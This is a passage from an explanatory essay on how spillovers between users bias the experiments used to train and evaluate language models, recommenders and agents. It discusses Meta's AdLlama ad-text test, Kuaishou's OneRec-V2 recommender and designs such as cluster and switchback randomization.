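A company could use experiments to measure the slope that training should follow, instead of correcting a reward. Wager and Xu do this with small random pay changes and a model of the market, but they tested the method only in simulations. Farias and colleagues prove that their Differences-in-Q's approach can guide policy updates, though Douyin used the estimator to evaluate changes, not to train a recommender.

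A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for a market experiment to adjust one by one. But a company also chooses a few settings that shape the training, such as a penalty for long answers or the weight that Meta gave to Love Reactions. It could train one model with a slightly higher setting and another with a slightly lower one, assign them to different clusters, and move the setting toward the value that did better. Ordinary training on individual responses would still adjust the parameters.

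The two settings would have to differ enough to produce a measurable effect. If the standard error of the difference between arms is 1% and the settings differ by 0.1, the slope has a standard error of 10% per unit. Halving the gap between settings doubles that error. This use of clusters is also only a proposal.

### Guidance for an uncertain choice

Companies often have to pick a design before they know which kind of spillover will matter most. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems*, suggest starting with four questions:

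- What kind of unit does the treatment change?
- What kind of unit does the company measure?
- Which shared resource could connect them?
- How long could the effects last?

The company then lists plausible spillovers at several strengths and simulates six designs on past data. Each design gets a risk score that combines bias, precision, contamination of the control arm, cost and similar concerns. The company picks the design with the lowest worst-case score and shortlists every design within 20% of that score.

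Shekhar and Howard applied the procedure to three public datasets, to which they added simulated spillovers. The procedure selected user randomization for online ads, a switchback design for a product recommender, and cluster randomization for a short-video recommender. In the video case, all six designs made the shortlist, so the procedure hardly narrowed the choice.

The four questions are more useful than the scores. To measure how far a test is from a full launch, Shekhar and Howard average the untreated share across several kinds of exposure. If a test treats half of the units, this average is about 0.5 whether it assigns users or clusters, so it can't show that clusters reduce spillover. Their contamination measure can show this, but it has a weight of 0.45, while two measures of precision have a combined weight of 1.55. They also favour switchbacks when carryover is the main threat,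 although they list carryover as the main risk of that design.

The criteria for a design should also be weighted differently for training than for a single launch. Bias doesn't cancel over many updates as sampling noise does, so reducing bias is worth some added noise in training. A design's score should also reflect whether its results arrive before the model changes and whether it can evaluate individual responses.

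### Ad text at Meta

Meta's AdLlama shows how interference could affect a language model that has learned from market data. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) describe how the model rewrites advertisers' text. They first trained a reward model on about 7 million pairs of human-written ads that differed only in their text, treating the ad with the higher click rate as better. On new pairs, the reward model picked the better text about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained AdLlama to write text that the reward model scored highly.

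From February 16 to April 25, 2024, Meta randomly gave each of 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained to imitate selected examples. AdLlama raised advertisers' click rates by 6.7% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 13.2%), from about 3.1% of views to 3.3%. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads.

Rivals in the same auctions could have lost some of what these advertisers gained. Suppose two shops compete for 1,000 ad views. People click on 3% of ads with the old text and 3.2% of those with the new text. If both shops have the same text, each gets 500 views. If only one has the new text, the platform expects more clicks from that shop's ad and gives it 600 views.

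| | Clicks for the first shop | Clicks for the second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both have the old text | 15 | 15 |
| Only the first has the new text | 19.2 | 12 |
| Both have the new text | 16 | 16 |

In the mixed case, the first shop gets 60% more clicks than its rival, but giving both shops the new text raises clicks by only 6.7%. The click rate is a better measure here, because the new text's rate of 3.2% is 6.7% higher than the old text's 3%, however the platform divides the views.

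But the click rate would also be misleading if people clicked on a fixed number of ads and the text only affected which ones. A test on half of the ads could then show 3.2% for the new text and 3% for the old, even though the average across all ads stayed at 3.1% before, during and after the launch.

Experiments on other platforms suggest that competing ads affect each other's results. In *Parallel Experimentation in a Competitive Advertising Marketplace* (2019), Lin, Nair and colleagues ran simultaneous tests for 16 advertisers and about 22 million users of the Chinese shopping site JD.com. Where an ad had a statistically significant effect, its main competitor's ads changed that effect by 32% to 122%. *SPORTSCausal* (2024) points out that total ad views hardly grow in the short run, so subsidized campaigns take views from others.

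In the AdLlama test, treated advertisers got significantly more clicks but not significantly more views. Jiang and colleagues take this as further evidence of a higher click rate, but the estimate for views was too imprecise to rule out a large shift of views from other advertisers. In the paper's units, views per advertiser rose by 54.6, with a standard error of 49.7, and clicks rose by 4.07. At a click rate of 3%, the estimated extra views would produce about 1.6 clicks, or 40% of the gain.

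The paper doesn't examine whether other advertisers lost clicks. Meta could look for such losses in its existing data by comparing control advertisers who faced many rivals given AdLlama with those who faced few. Because Meta assigned AdLlama at random, this comparison would be fair between advertisers who faced similar total numbers of rivals in the test.

A new test could put every advertiser competing for a given ad view in the same arm. *Randomization and The Pernicious Effects of Limited Budgets on Auction Experiments* (2016) describes this design and finds that separate budgets for the two arms greatly reduce bias in tests of which advertisers enter an auction. With this design, each AdLlama advertiser would have to approve text from both models. Some bias might remain, because bidders can react to the test itself. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*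 (2022) finds bias in ordinary auction tests whether they randomize users or advertisers.

AdLlama learned from a single round of past data, so an error in the test could not feed back into its training. Jiang and colleagues suggest training future versions on the results of the model's own ads. If better text only moved clicks between advertisers, each round of training would reward the model for writing ads that took more clicks from other advertisers.

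### Video recommendations at Kuaishou

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, already trains on this kind of feedback. Its OneRec-V2 recommender generates codes for videos much as a language model generates words. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares a reward model with a reward taken directly from users. The direct reward is based on how long someone watched a video compared with videos of similar length in their history. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch on this measure get +1, those with negative feedback such as a dislike get −1, and the rest get 0.

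The table gives changes on the main Kuaishou app relative to the previous recommender.

| Outcome | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |

The reward model increased likes and comments much more, while the three versions had similar effects on time in the app. The report gives no margins of error, so the small differences in time may be due to chance. All three versions also had a new architecture, which probably accounts for part of the improvement over the old system.

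Training the video recommender OneRec on user feedback worked better when the data included videos that OneRec itself had recommended. Video views fell by 0.9% and comments by 5.0% without those videos, whereas views rose by 0.7% and comments by 6.4% when they were included. But OneRec served only 25% of traffic at the time, and the older recommendation system was still producing data, so we can't tell from this test how OneRec would perform if it learned entirely from its own recommendations.

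New videos raise a more serious concern. When OneRec-V2 handled every request from a separate 1% of users, their views of videos with little or no history fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Because so few users were affected, total views of new videos on the main app would have fallen by only about 0.45%. Creators would hardly have noticed, and other users would still have shown the system which new videos were good.

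After a full launch, the same behaviour would reduce those views by nearly half. Creators might then produce less, and the recommender would have less data on new videos. An ordinary test on 1% of users measures the immediate gain in engagement but almost none of this later loss. Dividing both users and videos between the arms, as Su and colleagues did, would measure more of it.

### Private assistants and agents that share resources

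Ordinary user randomization is probably good enough for a private chat assistant. One person's recipe or essay rarely affects what another person asks for, and users don't compete for a limited supply of answers. A spillover a tenth the size of the effect would have shifted Meta's estimate of a 9.7% rise in Love Reactions by about one percentage point, well within the nine-point margin of error.

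Keeping each person in one arm also gives researchers time to see how that person adapts to a model. Li points out that users of an older model may have learned not to ask for things it did badly, so a test can initially miss an improvement. A switchback design would keep interrupting this adaptation.

The case for user randomization is weaker if both arms train on the same log. Cursor limits this problem by training each update mostly or entirely on the current checkpoint's data. A reward model trained on both arms' feedback could still carry information between them.

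Agents that act in the world are more likely to affect other users. If an agent books the last reservation at a restaurant, its user is happy and another customer goes elsewhere. The table lists possible ways for a company to test such agents, based on experiments in similar markets.

| Agent's task | What users share | Possible unit to assign | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying goods | Stock and prices | A city or product market, switched over time | Stock and prices may reset slowly |
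| Booking tables or rooms | Tables and rooms | A city, switched over time | Advance bookings carry over |
| Applying for jobs | Vacancies | A local job market | Hiring takes weeks, and markets are few |
| Editing shared code | A code repository | A repository or company | Shared libraries connect repositories |

Shared code may be the easiest of these to test, because a company can see who works on each repository. Suppose 80% of an agent's edits normally stay in the code. A new version makes its own user's edits 1 percentage point more likely to stay, but it also rewrites nearby code, so if all of someone's colleagues have the new version, that person's edits become 4 points less likely to stay.

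As with the padded emails, a test that assigns people individually would show only the direct gain of 1 point. If everyone had the new version, the share of edits that stayed would fall by 3 points, to 77%. Assigning whole repositories would show the loss, as long as few edits affected other repositories.

No published study appears to have measured interference directly in a language model's live training loop. The nearest evidence comes from recommendation and advertising systems. It includes the live test of shared training data by Oh and colleagues, but the results were too imprecise to rank the methods. A company with a coding agent could measure interference as Airbnb did with its fees, by assigning programmers to experimental arms individually in some repositories and assigning other repositories as a whole. Both tests would need to keep the same checkpoints throughout, because if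 the model changed every five hours, it would be hard to separate interference from improvement.
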